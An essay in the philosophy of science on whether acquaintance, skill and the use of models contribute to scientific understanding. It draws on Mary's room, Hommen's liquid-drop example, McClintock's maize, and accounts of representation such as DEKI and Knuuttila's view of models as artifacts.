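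According to the encyclopedia article *Knowledge argument*, Earl Conee answers that Mary becomes acquainted with red. For Conee, to be acquainted with something is to be familiar with it in the most direct way a person can be, and the most direct way to be aware of a quality is to experience it. This account fits the shopper's case well, since she is acquainted with the white for as long as she sees it.

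Grzankowski and Tye agree that Mary becomes acquainted with red, but deny that this is enough for her to know what it is like to see red. In their version, Mary wears contact lenses that let her see only in black and white, and paints her room before the lenses dissolve on her thirtieth birthday. If someone had put the wrong labels on the paint cans, she might look at a green wall and think "so this is what it's like to see red". She would be mistaken about what seeing red is like, even though she was acquainted with green. And if she looked at a red wall without thinking anything, she would be acquainted with red but still not know what it is like to see it. Knowing what it is like therefore requires knowing a true answer to a question.

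That seems to bring back Jackson's new fact. But Grzankowski and Tye think Mary could in principle have had any thought about red earlier. The difference is that she now bases her answer on her acquaintance with red. This seems the best of the responses, because it keeps both ideas that Cath finds in tension in *Knowing What It Is Like*: that people must have had an experience to know what it is like, and that they must know an answer to the question of what it is like. It also makes acquaintance part of how a person knows a truth, much as Pavese makes ability part of how a skilled person knows one.

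Mary's case is less helpful for the question about scientific understanding. While still in her room, she could explain why some people confuse red with green and predict which surfaces would look alike to them. She didn't need to see red to understand how colour vision works, unless that includes understanding what the experience is like. The memorizer's position is also less extreme than hers, because nothing she has seen resembles red, whereas someone who has never seen a pendulum has seen some things swing and others move slowly, and can probably imagine a long pendulum quite well.

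### Sellars's dilemma

Russell wanted acquaintance to support the rest of our knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* connects this idea with foundationalism, the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. Many foundationalists say these foundational beliefs rest on what is "given" in experience. Wilfrid Sellars attacked the given in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), and philosophers have since drawn a dilemma from his work.

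Suppose the builder watches a pendulum and comes to believe that it is swinging slowly. Either the builder's awareness has conceptual content, meaning that it presents the swing *as* slow, or it doesn't.

- If it doesn't, it can't justify the belief. Awareness that doesn't present the swing as slow or as fast is no more a reason to believe that it is slow than to believe that it is fast.
- If it does, it can support the belief. But then the builder is already taking the swing to be slow, which requires the concept of slowness and may itself need justification. This looks like ordinary propositional knowledge, or a step towards it, not a separate kind of knowledge.

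Richard Fumerton defends awareness without concepts. He holds that a belief is justified when the person is acquainted with the fact, with the thought, and with the correspondence between them. On this view, the builder would be directly aware of the slow swing, of the thought that it is slow, and of the match between the two. Critics can ask whether awareness of the match involves taking the thought to be true. If it does, the awareness has conceptual content, and if it doesn't, it is unclear how the awareness helps justify the belief.

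Miller's view suggests a reply in defence of awareness with concepts. Miller thinks that acquaintance may have some conceptual content without being reducible to propositional knowledge. A belief can also be based on acquaintance without being inferred from it as one proposition is inferred from another. Optical illusions support part of this reply. Two lines can look unequal to someone who knows they are equal, so seeing something as being a certain way is different from believing it is.

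But if the lines look unequal when they are equal, the experience is inaccurate. Acquaintance with this kind of content would no longer be like love, which can't be accurate or inaccurate. Defenders of acquaintance can therefore explain quite well how it justifies beliefs, or insist that it is nothing like a belief, but they can't easily do both.

Even so, the dilemma is about justification, and acquaintance might contribute to understanding in another way. Strevens distinguishes the security of a belief, which makes it knowledge, from its "perspicacity", which gives the person a grasp of what they believe. In Strevens's view, a belief can have either without the other. So acquaintance might improve someone's grasp of their beliefs even if it didn't justify them.

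### Grasp as acquaintance or as recognition

Philosophers often describe grasp in words that suggest acquaintance, such as "seeing" how things are connected. Linda Zagzebski argues that people can see these connections only first-hand. Likewise, nobody can be acquainted with London on a friend's behalf. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on understanding notes that nobody can believe something on a friend's behalf either, and people still pass on knowledge by telling each other things.

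Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, comes close to equating grasp with acquaintance. On this view, grasping an explanation takes "a more intimate acquaintance with the structure of the explanation" than knowing it does. Suppose someone knows Newton's laws, and knows from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but can't see how. They know the explanation of Kepler's laws without grasping it. To grasp it, they would have to apprehend directly how the laws fit together. Strevens adds that people might be unable to put what they grasp into words. Someone who has played with an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system, may grasp why planets sometimes seem to move backwards across the sky but be able to explain it only by showing others the orrery.

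This person lacks acquaintance with an explanation, not with the planets. This kind of acquaintance is therefore closer to Russell's acquaintance with the relation *before* than to the builder's familiarity with pendulums. Strevens also says very little about what direct apprehension is, a question he calls perhaps the deepest in philosophy.

Others have tried to fill the gap with conscious experience. In *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, David Bourget describes Jane, who already knows all about the dangers of smoking but quits only when a colleague gets cancer. He says she now has a better grasp of facts she already believed. McSweeney, in *Why Mary Left Her Room*, argues that people grasp something when what they experience matches what they had been thinking about, and that grasping is neither belief nor propositional knowledge. However, Jane's case is weak evidence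 about understanding, because the danger may simply matter more to her now, without her knowing any more about how smoke damages the lungs.

On Strevens's more definite 2024 account, grasp is an ability to recognize things, and acquaintance is one way to gain it. Dog owners grasp what a dog is because they have spent time with dogs, even if they know no biology. But people can recognize things they have never encountered. Most readers of the news have a fairly good grasp of what a planet around another star is, because they would recognize one if they were orbiting it in a spacecraft. They have a much weaker grasp of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, because they have little or no idea how to detect it.

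A person can also recognize every instance of a property without understanding the property. Strevens invents the word "thrime" for a prime number between 15 and 30. A child who has learned only that the thrimes are 17, 19, 23 and 29 can pick them all out without knowing what a thrime is. Strevens therefore requires that whatever enables a person to think about a property also enables them to recognize it. The child doesn't meet this requirement, because they use the word to think about thrimes and the list to recognize them.

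After the Second World War, physicists hired people with no scientific training to search thousands of photographs for the tracks of protons and other particles. Some of these scanners became extremely good at it with hardly any idea what a proton was. Strevens explains that they couldn't have recognized protons without physicists to prepare the photographs. A defender of acquaintance can explain the case equally well by saying that the scanners were acquainted with tracks, not with protons.

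The case of Mary shows the difference between the two accounts more clearly. Suppose she identifies red surfaces by measuring the wavelengths of their light with a spectrometer in her room. She also thinks of red in terms of those wavelengths, so she thinks about it in the same way that she recognizes it. Strevens suggests treating the sense organs as no different in principle from artificial detectors. On the 2024 account, Mary can therefore grasp the colour of a tomato very well without ever having seen red, whereas she can't if grasp requires direct awareness.

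The 2024 account makes acquaintance useful but not necessary. The 2013 description supports an acquaintance view, but only slightly, because an ability explains its example just as well. Someone who sees how Newton's laws entail Kepler's can work through the steps, unlike someone who merely trusts a teacher. Hommen, who thinks models can acquaint scientists with phenomena, needs a case in which acquaintance improves a scientist's understanding and no new ability explains the improvement.

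## Becoming acquainted with the world through models

An ecologist who has worked with the Lotka–Volterra equations for years may sense at once how the cycles in hare and lynx numbers will change if the lynx start dying faster, even if she has never seen a lynx. She is familiar with the model, whereas a trapper may have known its target, the animals themselves, all his life without ever seeing an equation. Anyone who thinks that models acquaint scientists with the world has to explain how working with a model could make someone familiar with its target.

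Suppose the trapper now learns the model. Next winter he notices that lynx are plentiful and hares are getting scarce, and he recognizes the start of the lynx's decline. He has become familiar with the animals through the model, but only because he was already among them. The ecologist knows the model but lacks this familiarity, like someone who has studied a map of London but never been there.

Lord Kelvin, the nineteenth-century physicist, conflated understanding a model with understanding the phenomenon it represents. De Regt and colleagues quote his test of whether we understand a subject in physics: "Can we make a mechanical model of it?" But de Regt's distinction between understanding a theory and understanding a phenomenon applies to models too. For example, Kelvin modelled atoms as vortices, like smoke rings, in an invisible fluid that turned out not to exist.

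### Hommen on poetic understanding

Hommen asks how scientists can learn truths from models they know to be false. The usual answer is that they work out what happens in the model, then use its similarities to the target to turn the result into a claim about the target. Hommen objects that this is circular, because scientists would have to investigate the target directly to find out which similarities hold, and then they wouldn't need the model.

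His alternative comes from the later work of Ludwig Wittgenstein, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Some things puzzle us even when we have all the relevant facts in front of us. Someone looking at a puzzle picture may see every branch of a tree but not the man hidden among them.
2. What this person misses is an "aspect", the way the parts are organized. When she finally sees the man, no line in the picture has changed.
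3. The best way to show someone an aspect is an "aesthetic description", which compares the thing with something else. We say "here are his eyes", although there are only lines.
4. The borrowed words take on a "secondary meaning". Wittgenstein imagines someone who has learned "lighter" and "darker" from colours and then arranges the vowels from dark to light as u, o, a, e, i. He can't explain what he means without using the colour words. The word "bank" is different, because we can explain what a river bank is without mentioning money.
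5. To understand words used in this way, a person must be acquainted with the thing they describe, because the thing itself is part of what they mean.
6. Scientific models are aesthetic descriptions. A model can therefore be false in its primary meaning but true in its secondary meaning, and it can acquaint scientists directly with its target.

The first four steps are plausible, but their examples all concern things that people can see or hear. Nobody can see an atomic nucleus, so its aspect can't dawn on them as they look at it. Hommen recognizes this, and says it would be absurd to treat acquaintance with a nucleus as a sensation. Following Wittgenstein, he describes such acquaintance as a feeling *for* a thing rather than a feeling *of* it. People have this feeling when they can deal with the thing competently, and they gain it by intervening, testing, observing and remodelling.

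This makes the account more believable, but Hommen's acquaintance is now much closer to skill than to Russell's acquaintance. It also leaves the difficulty about models and targets unsolved for people who don't deal with the target, such as a student who has only read about the model of the nucleus and, unlike a physicist who fires neutrons at uranium, has never dealt with nuclei.

### The liquid drop

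Hommen's main example is the liquid-drop model, which treats an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. Physicists use it to estimate a nucleus's binding energy, the energy it would take to pull all its protons and neutrons apart. They measure this in millions of electronvolts (MeV). For a nucleus with Z protons and A particles altogether, the semi-empirical mass formula, also called the Bethe–Weizsäcker formula, gives the binding energy B as:

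B = 15.75A − 17.8A^(2/3) − 0.711Z²/A^(1/3) − 23.7(A − 2Z)²/A + δ

Textbooks give slightly different coefficients, because physicists choose them to fit measured energies. The most common kind of iron, iron-56, has 26 protons and 30 neutrons, so Z is 26 and A is 56. The five terms are:

- **Volume (+882.0 MeV).** The nuclear force has a very short range, so each particle attracts only its neighbours. The total attraction therefore grows in proportion to the number of particles, just as boiling away twice as much water takes twice as much heat.
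- **Surface (−260.5 MeV).** Particles at the surface have fewer neighbours, so the first term overestimates the attraction. The volume of a drop is proportional to A, so its surface area is proportional to A^(2/3). The same effect produces surface tension in water.
- **Repulsion (−125.6 MeV).** Protons repel one another electrically. The energy of a charged ball is proportional to the square of its charge divided by its radius, and the radius is proportional to A^(1/3).
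- **Asymmetry (−6.8 MeV).** Quantum mechanics doesn't allow two identical particles to occupy the same state. If there are more neutrons than protons, the extra neutrons have to occupy states of higher energy, which makes the nucleus less tightly bound.
- **Pairing (+1.5 MeV).** Protons tend to pair with protons, and neutrons with neutrons. When there is an even number of each, δ is 11.18/√A. It is zero when A is odd, and negative when both numbers are odd.

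The total is 490.6 MeV. The measured value is about 492.3 MeV, so the error is about a third of one percent.

This success weakens Hommen's argument that the usual account is circular. Physicists can fit the five coefficients to nuclei they have measured and then use the formula for nuclei they haven't. So they need to investigate some nuclei directly, but not every nucleus they apply the model to.

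### What the formula leaves unsaid

Hommen thinks that the formula refines the original poetic description rather than making the drop unnecessary, and that words such as "surface" keep their secondary meaning. Physicists learn from the drop mainly how the features of a nucleus are connected, and he holds that they can express these connections only in terms of the drop.

Nuclear fission, which he mentions, is probably his best case. In December 1938 Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it by picturing a uranium nucleus as a wobbling drop. As the drop stretches, its surface grows, which takes energy, but its protons move further apart, which releases energy. If it stretches far enough, it forms a waist and splits. According to the formula, when a uranium-236 nucleus splits into equal halves, the surface energy rises by about 177 MeV and the energy of repulsion falls by about 360 MeV, so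 the split releases roughly 185 MeV. The actual figure is around 200 MeV.

The picture of a drop adds something to the formula, which applies only to round nuclei and doesn't cover stretching or waists. But we can state what the picture adds, as the previous paragraph did. Even "surface" has a fairly plain meaning here, namely the region where particles have fewer neighbours.

Hommen could answer that "region" and "neighbour" are borrowed words too. He holds that all meaning is ineffable to some degree, and that models differ from other scientific representations only in being more poetic. But if so, the memorizer's formula for the pendulum is also partly poetic, and Hommen hasn't identified a special kind of knowledge that the memorizer lacks.

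Hommen even applies the account to the idealized pendulum, whose rod has no mass. This example seems to count against him, because we can say exactly what the idealization means. If a uniform rod has one percent of the mass of the weight, its mass shortens the period by less than a tenth of one percent. "Massless" just means too light to matter. Hommen is right that scientists can't always remove an idealization so easily, and he cites work on how drops of liquid form. But needing a false assumption to make a prediction doesn't mean that we can't say what it is.

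A rival model of the nucleus creates a similar problem. Nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 or 82, are more tightly bound than the drop formula implies. The shell model explains this by treating each particle as moving almost freely in its own orbit, unlike a molecule jostling its neighbours in a liquid. Hommen says that the wave and particle models of light can both be true in their secondary meanings, much as one drawing can be seen as a duck or as a rabbit. But he says that the shell model superseded the drop model, whereas physicists often combine the two by adding a correction for shells to a formula based on the drop. They couldn't do this if each model's content could be expressed only in its own vocabulary.

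### Can anyone check ineffable knowledge?

Hommen argues that practical success provides a check on a model even if nobody can state what the model conveys. A borrowed word brings related vocabulary with it. Once physicists describe a nucleus as having a surface, they can ask whether it has surface tension and whether it can wobble or split. If the whole vocabulary helps them deal with nuclei, the description is true. Hommen adds that they don't have to infer its truth from their success, because the familiarity they gain in succeeding makes it evident.

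This is a good answer to the charge that all poetic descriptions are equally good. But a computer that applies the formula also gets 490.6 MeV, so the match with the measured value supports the formula, not any further content that only an acquainted physicist has. We could compare physicists who think in terms of the drop with others who have only the formula. If the first group were quicker to think of fission, as they might well be, that would show that they had gained an ability.

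False theories can also be successful. Chemists who believed in phlogiston reliably obtained metals from their ores, but their success didn't make it evident that phlogiston existed. Hommen could say that their theory was true in a secondary meaning, but he would then need to explain how a successful theory could be false.

### McClintock and her maize

Acquaintance should be easier to find where scientists work with the thing they are studying. The best-known example is Barbara McClintock, who discovered in maize that some pieces of DNA can move to new places in the chromosomes. In a 1983 biography, Evelyn Fox Keller attributed much of McClintock's success to what McClintock called "a feeling for the organism", an intimate familiarity with individual plants. American Scientist's *Corny Creativity* reports that she advised researchers to be patient enough to "hear what the material has to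 say to you". When she studied chromosomes under the microscope, she felt that she was among them. The essay *Church of Reality* quotes her as saying, "I was part of the system."

Such remarks are vivid, but they are limited evidence of how she reached her conclusions. The New York Review of Books complained in its review of the biography that McClintock had given Keller "almost no account of her feelings and motives".

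Her method also depended on inference. A mobile piece of DNA can land in a gene for purple pigment and stop the gene working. If it leaves the gene in one cell of a growing kernel, that cell's descendants make pigment and form a purple spot. The earlier it leaves, the larger the spot. McClintock could see the spots but had to infer what was happening to the genes. Today in Science History quotes her explanation of how she could work for two years without knowing the outcome: the material showed her the next step each time, because she was fitting everything into a new overall pattern.

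The geneticist Evelyn Witkin recalls on the website of the Exploratorium, a science museum in San Francisco, that McClintock once showed her an ear of corn and asked what she saw. Witkin saw only spots. When McClintock asked whether she didn't see that they were paired, Witkin suddenly saw two small spots and two large ones. About ten minutes later McClintock called to tell her to forget it. McClintock had tested herself and found that it is very easy to see pairs among random spots if they can be any distance apart.

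This is what Hommen means by noticing an aspect, but the aspect wasn't real. McClintock knew maize as well as anyone, and she still made the mistake. She corrected it with a point anyone can state about random patterns. Witkin also admired her rigour and her skill in planning experiments, so it's hard to say how much of her success came from acquaintance.

### Knowing an organism and knowing what it stands for

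McClintock was studying maize itself. Her familiarity with it could not have established that other organisms also have mobile DNA, which, according to American Scientist, became clear only in the 1970s. Many biologists face this problem all the time because they work on a model organism, a species they study intensively in the hope that the results will apply to others, especially humans.

The embodied knowledge that Leonelli describes in *The Impure Nature of Biological Knowledge* (2009) also helps biologists follow protocols, calibrate instruments and find their way around a laboratory or field site. But much of it is knowledge of the organism they work with. Ankeny and Leonelli warn in *Model Organisms* (2020) that this organism is easy to confuse with the phenomenon under study. A geneticist who breeds fruit flies, for example, usually wants to know about something that flies share with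 many other species.

Research on alcoholism shows how wide the gap between a model and its target can be. Mice don't usually drink much alcohol, and prefer water if they have the choice. Researchers therefore agreed on conditions that an experiment must meet before they would treat a drinking animal as a model of a human alcoholic. The animal must drink by mouth and of its own accord, take enough to affect its body, and want the alcohol for its effects rather than its taste or calories. It must also be willing to work for alcohol, and must develop tolerance and dependence. A technician who had looked after mice for thirty years couldn't have discovered from the mice alone that these were the right conditions, because that required knowledge of human drinkers.

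Even the organism in the laboratory is partly a product of research. Stock centres supply standard strains, and laboratories keep food, light and temperature constant. A botanist might know the laboratory strains of thale cress, a small weed, extremely well and still be surprised by how the plant grows at a roadside. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda argue that biologists build their models from selected parts of an organism, not the whole. If so, some of what a biologist knows about her zebrafish, such as how they behave at feeding time, may not even be knowledge of the model.

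Ankeny and Leonelli think familiarity and affection can shape what biologists come to understand. They imagine a researcher who studies a coral reef because she loves the tropics. Her feelings may keep her working long enough to discover something, but they give her colleagues no reason to accept the reef as a model of anything else.

### Can a scientist know a thing as we know a person?

People who talk about a feeling for their material often sound as if they were describing a friend. Hasok Chang calls a relationship "second-person" when each side treats the other as a "you". Some people clearly have such relationships with animals. Chang asks, without answering, whether scientists could also know and respond to the habits, temperaments and preferences of their apparatus and specimens in more than a metaphorical sense.

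Scientists probably can't get to know things in literally the way they get to know people. An experimenter may learn that an old balance drifts on damp days and adjust her work to suit it, but the balance doesn't adjust to her. The comparison is still useful, because we get to know people partly by finding out that we were wrong about them, and a scientist can find out that she was wrong about a specimen when it does something she didn't expect. An ecologist can also be surprised by the Lotka–Volterra equations, but only about what follows from her own assumptions. Working with the equations won't show her that real hares die of a disease she left out.

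### X-ray images and bicycle wheels

Photographs and X-ray images fall somewhere between a model and its target. Michael Polanyi describes a medical student learning to diagnose lung disease from X-ray images. At first the student can see only the heart and ribs, with a few blotches between them, and suspects the experts are making things up. After some weeks of looking and listening, he begins to see the lungs, and then scars and signs of disease.

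Trainees learn the words and the images together. A textbook may warn that one kind of shadow is easily mistaken for another. A student who has never seen either can repeat the warning but has little idea how alike they look or how to tell them apart. The descriptions, in turn, help trainees notice features they would otherwise have overlooked.

This is a convincing case of getting to know one thing through another, because the patient's own lungs help produce the image. If the lungs change, so does the next image. An equation for the spread of a lung disease isn't connected in this way to any particular patient, unless someone keeps supplying it with new measurements. But the trainee has also learned to recognize disease, so the case doesn't separate acquaintance from skill.

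Some researchers in science education argue that students need to feel physical phenomena as well as read about them. Someone who has pushed an empty trolley and then a full one knows from experience what it means for a larger mass to need a larger force. In 2015, the psychologist Carly Kontra and her colleagues had students tilt the axle of spinning bicycle wheels, which resist in a surprising way, and found that this brief experience improved their scores on a later quiz about angular momentum. In a 2016 study of lessons on circular motion, Mina Johnson-Glenberg and her colleagues found that students who moved their bodies in more immersive settings did no better immediately afterwards but did better a week later.

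Bodily experience can also mislead. Passengers in a braking car feel as if something is throwing them forward, though nothing is. People mostly feel the pressure of whatever is touching them, so someone sitting still in a chair feels a push, while someone who has just jumped from a high diving board feels none despite accelerating at about 9.8 metres per second squared. A student who relied on that feeling alone would get the relation between force and acceleration wrong, so the experience helps only if the student also learns to interpret it.

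The experiments also don't give Hommen a case in which acquaintance improves understanding without adding an ability, because the students who did better had become better at answering questions. Researchers would need two groups who could solve every problem equally well, only one of which had felt the wheel resist, and some reason to say that the group that had felt it understood angular momentum better.

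## Models as artifacts

Hommen and most of his critics assume that a model has a target and that people use the model to learn about that target. Philosophers disagree about how people do this, and some deny that it explains why models are valuable. If a model is valuable because of what people can do with it, skill with the model might be part of the understanding they gain, not just a way of gaining it.

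### Learning about one thing by studying another

*Scientific Representation*, by Nguyen and Frigg, opens with a shipbuilder who has to choose a new engine for an ocean liner. A wrong guess would be expensive, so the shipbuilder tows a small model of the liner through a tank, measures the water's resistance, and translates the result into a claim about the liner. Philosophers call this surrogative reasoning because the model serves as a surrogate for its target, the liner. On the standard view, people can reason this way because the model represents the target.

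The model need not be a physical object. In another of their examples, a stunt planner has to work out how fast a car must go to jump the gap in a half-open drawbridge. The planner imagines a ball flying off a slope in a vacuum and uses Newton's laws to find the lowest speed that will get it across:

v = √(gl(1 − cos α)/sin 2α)

Here l is the length of the bridge and α is the angle of its raised halves. For a 60-metre bridge raised to 30 degrees, v is about 9.5 metres per second, or 34 kilometres per hour. The model describes a ball in a vacuum, so the planner still has to decide what this result means for a car.

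Nguyen and Frigg insist that we distinguish representing something from representing it accurately. If the shipbuilder had used an empty barrel as the model, it would still have been a model of the liner, though a bad one. They also want to allow for models with no target, such as a model of a ship that nobody ever builds.

### The DEKI account

Roman Frigg and James Nguyen have developed an account of representation called DEKI, which Sartori defends in a modified form. It starts with someone interpreting an object, for example by treating a piece of shaped wax as a ship's hull. The object then represents a target if it meets four conditions, whose initials give the account its name:

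1. Denotation: the model refers to the target, much as a name refers to a person.
2. Exemplification: the model has certain properties and also refers to them, as a sample does. A swatch in a curtain shop exemplifies its colour and fabric, but not the country it came from.
3. Keying up: a key converts these properties into the ones that users want to attribute to the target.
4. Imputation: users attribute the converted properties to the target, rightly or wrongly.

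The model is accurate in these respects if the target has the properties that users attribute to it. Because of the key, the model doesn't have to resemble the target. For example, chemists use a key to infer a liquid's acidity from the colour of litmus paper, though colour doesn't resemble acidity.

Finding the right key can be difficult. Suppose the model ship is one twenty-fifth as long as the liner. For the two to make waves of the same shape, the shipbuilder must tow the model at one fifth of the liner's speed, because the matching speed varies with the square root of the length. The liner's wave resistance is then about 25³, or 15,625, times the model's. Friction follows a different rule, so engineers calculate it separately. A shipbuilder who multiplied the measured resistance by 25 would choose an engine that was far too weak.

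### Knuuttila's alternative

The philosopher Tarja Knuuttila thinks accounts like this one take too much for granted, because to have a key, scientists must already know a great deal about both the model and the target. In *Models, Fictions and Artifacts*, Knuuttila (2020) argues that much of this knowledge comes from building and using models. She therefore treats models as epistemic artifacts, meaning things that people make from particular materials and symbols to answer particular questions.

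The Lotka–Volterra model illustrates this. Ecologists in the 1920s often attributed fluctuations in animal numbers to changes in the environment. Vito Volterra wanted to know whether predators and prey could produce fluctuations by themselves, so he imagined a system that contained nothing else. He had also wanted for decades to bring the methods of physics, especially differential calculus, into biology. To use calculus, he had to let the populations vary continuously, as if there could be ten and a half lynx. To keep the equations manageable, he treated all the members of a species as alike. Knuuttila stresses that Volterra wasn't trying to depict any particular population realistically. He could answer his question because of the omissions that make the model look like a poor picture of hares and lynx.

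Knuuttila also thinks philosophers pay too little attention to what models are made of. *Modelling and representing* (Knuuttila 2011) distinguishes the mode of a model, such as equations or diagrams, from its medium, such as ink or living tissue. Being able to write an equation down and rearrange it matters a great deal, though the choice of ink or chalk rarely does. For example, according to the historian Ursula Klein, nineteenth-century chemists used chemical formulas as "paper tools", trying out different models of a reaction by rearranging letters and numbers on the page.

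A change of mode can also change what people can find out. Volterra's equations are easy to work with, but they describe whole populations, so nobody can use them to study what happens when particular hares and lynx live close together. A simulation that tracks each animal makes this possible.

Knuuttila cites experiments by the psychologist Jiajie Zhang, who studied different versions of noughts and crosses. In one version, players take turns to choose a number from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three numbers that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to noughts and crosses because the numbers can be arranged in a square with the rows 8 1 6, 3 5 7 and 4 9 2, where every line of three adds up to 15 and no other three numbers do. A player who holds 8 and 5 needs only 2 to win. These numbers form an obvious diagonal on the square, but a beginner playing the number game has to calculate to find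 the threat.

This is a problem for Frigg and Nguyen's treatment of mathematical models. In their view, Volterra's equations only describe the model, an imaginary system that scientists use the equations to picture, much as readers of a novel picture its characters. Knuuttila objects that scientists can inspect one another's equations but not one another's imaginings, and that nobody can imagine the workings of a very complex computer model. These are good reasons not to identify models with imaginary systems, but Sartori points out that defenders of DEKI can treat a mathematical model as an abstract structure instead. Even then, people may reason much better with one description of a structure than with another, so Knuuttila is right that an account of how people learn from models has to include the notation.

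### A parser and the word "bear"

Knuuttila and the sociologist Martina Merz argued in 2009 that people can gain understanding from a model that doesn't realistically depict anything in the mind. Their example is a parser, a computer program that works out the grammar of a text. The parser first lists every reading a word can have, then applies rules to eliminate those that don't fit the neighbouring words. For example, "bear" can be a noun or, as in "they bear the cost", a verb. A rule that a verb can't come straight after "the" leaves only the noun in "the bear slept".

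The builders wanted a program that would label words correctly, whether or not people do it the same way. The program doesn't describe human linguistic competence, which is speakers' knowledge of their language. People who hear "the bear slept" know what bears are and usually know what the conversation is about. They probably don't list all the possible readings and cross them out one by one.

The builders nonetheless learn about language. They have to state each rule precisely enough for a computer to apply it, and they find out where it fails by running it on real text. For example, a rule that "bear" is a verb after "to" works for "hard to bear" but not for "we came to bear country". By correcting such mistakes, linguists can learn how much of a sentence's grammar they can recover from neighbouring words alone, and which grammatical categories they can apply consistently.

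The example shows that linguists can learn from a model that doesn't represent human competence, but not that the model represents nothing. The parser labels words in a text, and its labels can be right or wrong. Sartori counts measuring and detecting devices as representations, including the water fleas that biologists use to detect poisons in water. By the same reasoning, the parser's output represents the text. The parser's builders learn from its errors because they can compare its labels with the words' actual roles.

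### Doing without representation

Knuuttila accepts that many models represent their targets successfully. Guilherme Sanches de Oliveira rejects representation as an explanation of why modelling works. As Sartori reports, he argued in 2021 that accounts of models as representations combine two claims that don't fit together: that models are representations, and that modelling is valuable because they are. The argument goes roughly as follows:

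1. Nearly everyone now agrees that what a model represents depends partly on its users.
2. Users can therefore have a model that represents its target but misrepresents it badly.
3. If bad models represent their targets too, representation can't be what makes good models valuable.

Sartori replies that good models are valuable because they represent *accurately*, and that accuracy doesn't depend on what users think. Someone can decide that a pencil is a model of the universe, but that doesn't make it an accurate one. This reply seems to defeat the argument. A false map and a correct map both represent a city, but only the correct one helps people find their way, and it couldn't be correct if it didn't represent the city at all.

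But accuracy does little to explain the shipbuilder's success. Sartori defines a model as accurate if the target has the properties that users attribute to it. Saying that the shipbuilder succeeded because the model was accurate therefore comes close to saying that the shipbuilder's conclusions were true because they were true. A better explanation is that water flows around both hulls according to the same laws, and that engineers have learned how to allow for the difference in size. Sartori accepts that scientists must look beyond a model to justify conclusions about its target, for instance to well-tested theories and other models. Knuuttila largely agrees, and adds that scientists build some of the justification into a model when they construct it from established theories, data and methods.

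Sanches de Oliveira proposes that models work like ordinary tools. People who handle a model acquire skills that help them deal with other things, if similar actions work on both. Similarly, someone who has turned a screw with a butter knife has learned something about using a screwdriver, though the knife doesn't represent the screwdriver.

This is plausible for the knife, but less so for the towing tank. Someone could be very good at towing model ships and still choose the wrong engine, because the skill doesn't include the rule for converting the results. Sanches de Oliveira could describe the rule as a guide to action instead of a key. But the shipbuilder would do the same calculation for the same reason, to find out how much resistance the liner will meet. So it is hard to see what we gain by refusing to say that the model represents the liner.

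### Combining the two views

Sartori proposes to combine the views by treating representation as one use of models among several. On this proposal, a model is an object that people interpret and use to exemplify certain properties, whether or not it has a target. For example, the economist James Tobin built a model in 1970 to challenge Milton Friedman's claims about how money affects the economy. Tobin started from assumptions very different from Friedman's but got the same pattern of cycles, which showed that the pattern alone couldn't prove Friedman right.

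Knuuttila thinks Tobin's model showed what is possible and had no actual economy as its target. Sartori suggests that we can also read it as claiming that actual economies *could* work in this way. This reading explains how Tobin and Friedman could disagree about the same thing. But such a permissive key risks making almost any model represent something, and the dispute with Knuuttila would then be mostly about terminology.

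Sartori's discussion of practice bears more directly on skill. Biologists sometimes use one organism to develop techniques that they later apply to another. This needn't involve representation, just as a carpenter can practise on tables before making chairs without thinking of the tables as representing chairs. But a biologist who wants to transfer a genetic technique from fruit flies to mice has to assume that the two are alike in the relevant ways, or know how to adjust for the differences. The more theory a technique requires, the more its transfer depends on such assumptions, which people can state as propositions. Improvements in technique can in turn lead to better theories.

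### Models for making things

Engineers often model things that don't exist yet. Pincock and Poznic (2024), in *Non-Representational Models and Objectual Understanding*, call a model a design model when people use it as a plan for making something. One of their examples is the reaction that turns carbon dioxide and hydrogen into methane and water:

CO₂ + 4H₂ → CH₄ + 2H₂O

If a chemist uses this equation to describe the reaction and finds that it gives the wrong amount of hydrogen, she will correct the equation. But if an engineer using it as a plan finds that the reactor gets only three molecules of hydrogen for each molecule of carbon dioxide, he will add hydrogen and leave the equation alone. Pincock and Poznic compare this with a shopping list, an example they adapt from Elizabeth Anscombe. A shopper whose basket doesn't match the list changes the basket's contents, whereas a detective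 recording the shopper's purchases changes the list.

Their main case is a type of plant, already built at full scale in Copenhagen, in which microorganisms carry out this reaction. The plant takes in biogas, which is about 60 percent methane and 40 percent carbon dioxide, and should produce gas that is at least 95 percent methane. According to the equation, converting all the carbon dioxide in 100 cubic metres of biogas takes 160 cubic metres of hydrogen. Engineers judge a plan for such a plant by whether they can easily use it, whether it makes clear how to build the plant, and how well the finished plant would serve its purpose, for instance by storing energy at a reasonable cost.

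Pincock and Poznic claim that anyone who grasps a good enough design model understands its target, and that a better model gives them a better understanding. This conflicts with Dellsén's account, on which understanding always requires a dependency model. Linnemann and Michels, who revise that account, leave design models for future work. Pincock and Poznic argue that if dependency models provide understanding because they help people intervene in the world, design models should provide it too, since they show people how to make things.

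The claim about degrees seems wrong. If hydrogen became much more expensive, a plan for a plant that uses a lot of it would become a worse plan, but the engineers who drew it up wouldn't understand the process any less. The more basic claim is more plausible, because Pincock and Poznic think that grasping a model includes being able to apply it to new cases, not just following instructions. Dellsén could reply that engineers can do this only because they know what the output depends on, such as the supply of hydrogen, so they have grasped a dependency model.

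Understanding a design model may consist in knowing a proposition, even though the model's instructions are neither true nor false. Nobody can grasp "add four molecules of hydrogen" just by believing it, but for every good plan there is a true proposition, that this is a way to make the product. Stanley and Williamson think know-how consists in knowing propositions of this form, so they could say the same about grasping a design model.

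### Is skill part of what people learn from a model?

If Knuuttila is right, people learn from models by building and manipulating them, which takes skill, but that skill isn't necessarily part of what they come to understand. The parser's builders can publish their findings, and linguists who have never written a rule can read them. Similarly, the shipbuilder can tell the liner's owner how powerful the engine has to be. But this doesn't give the owner the ability to answer the next question, such as what would happen if the liner carried a heavier load. If that ability is part of understanding, as de Regt thinks, people who learn to use the model gain understanding that they don't pass on with its results.

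This argument works as well on the representational view. DEKI requires people to interpret a model, notice the properties that matter and apply a key, and they can do each of these well or badly. Sartori agrees that interpretation takes practice, as it does for trainees learning to read X-ray images. So a representationalist can agree that people need skill to learn from models, and can count that skill as part of their understanding.

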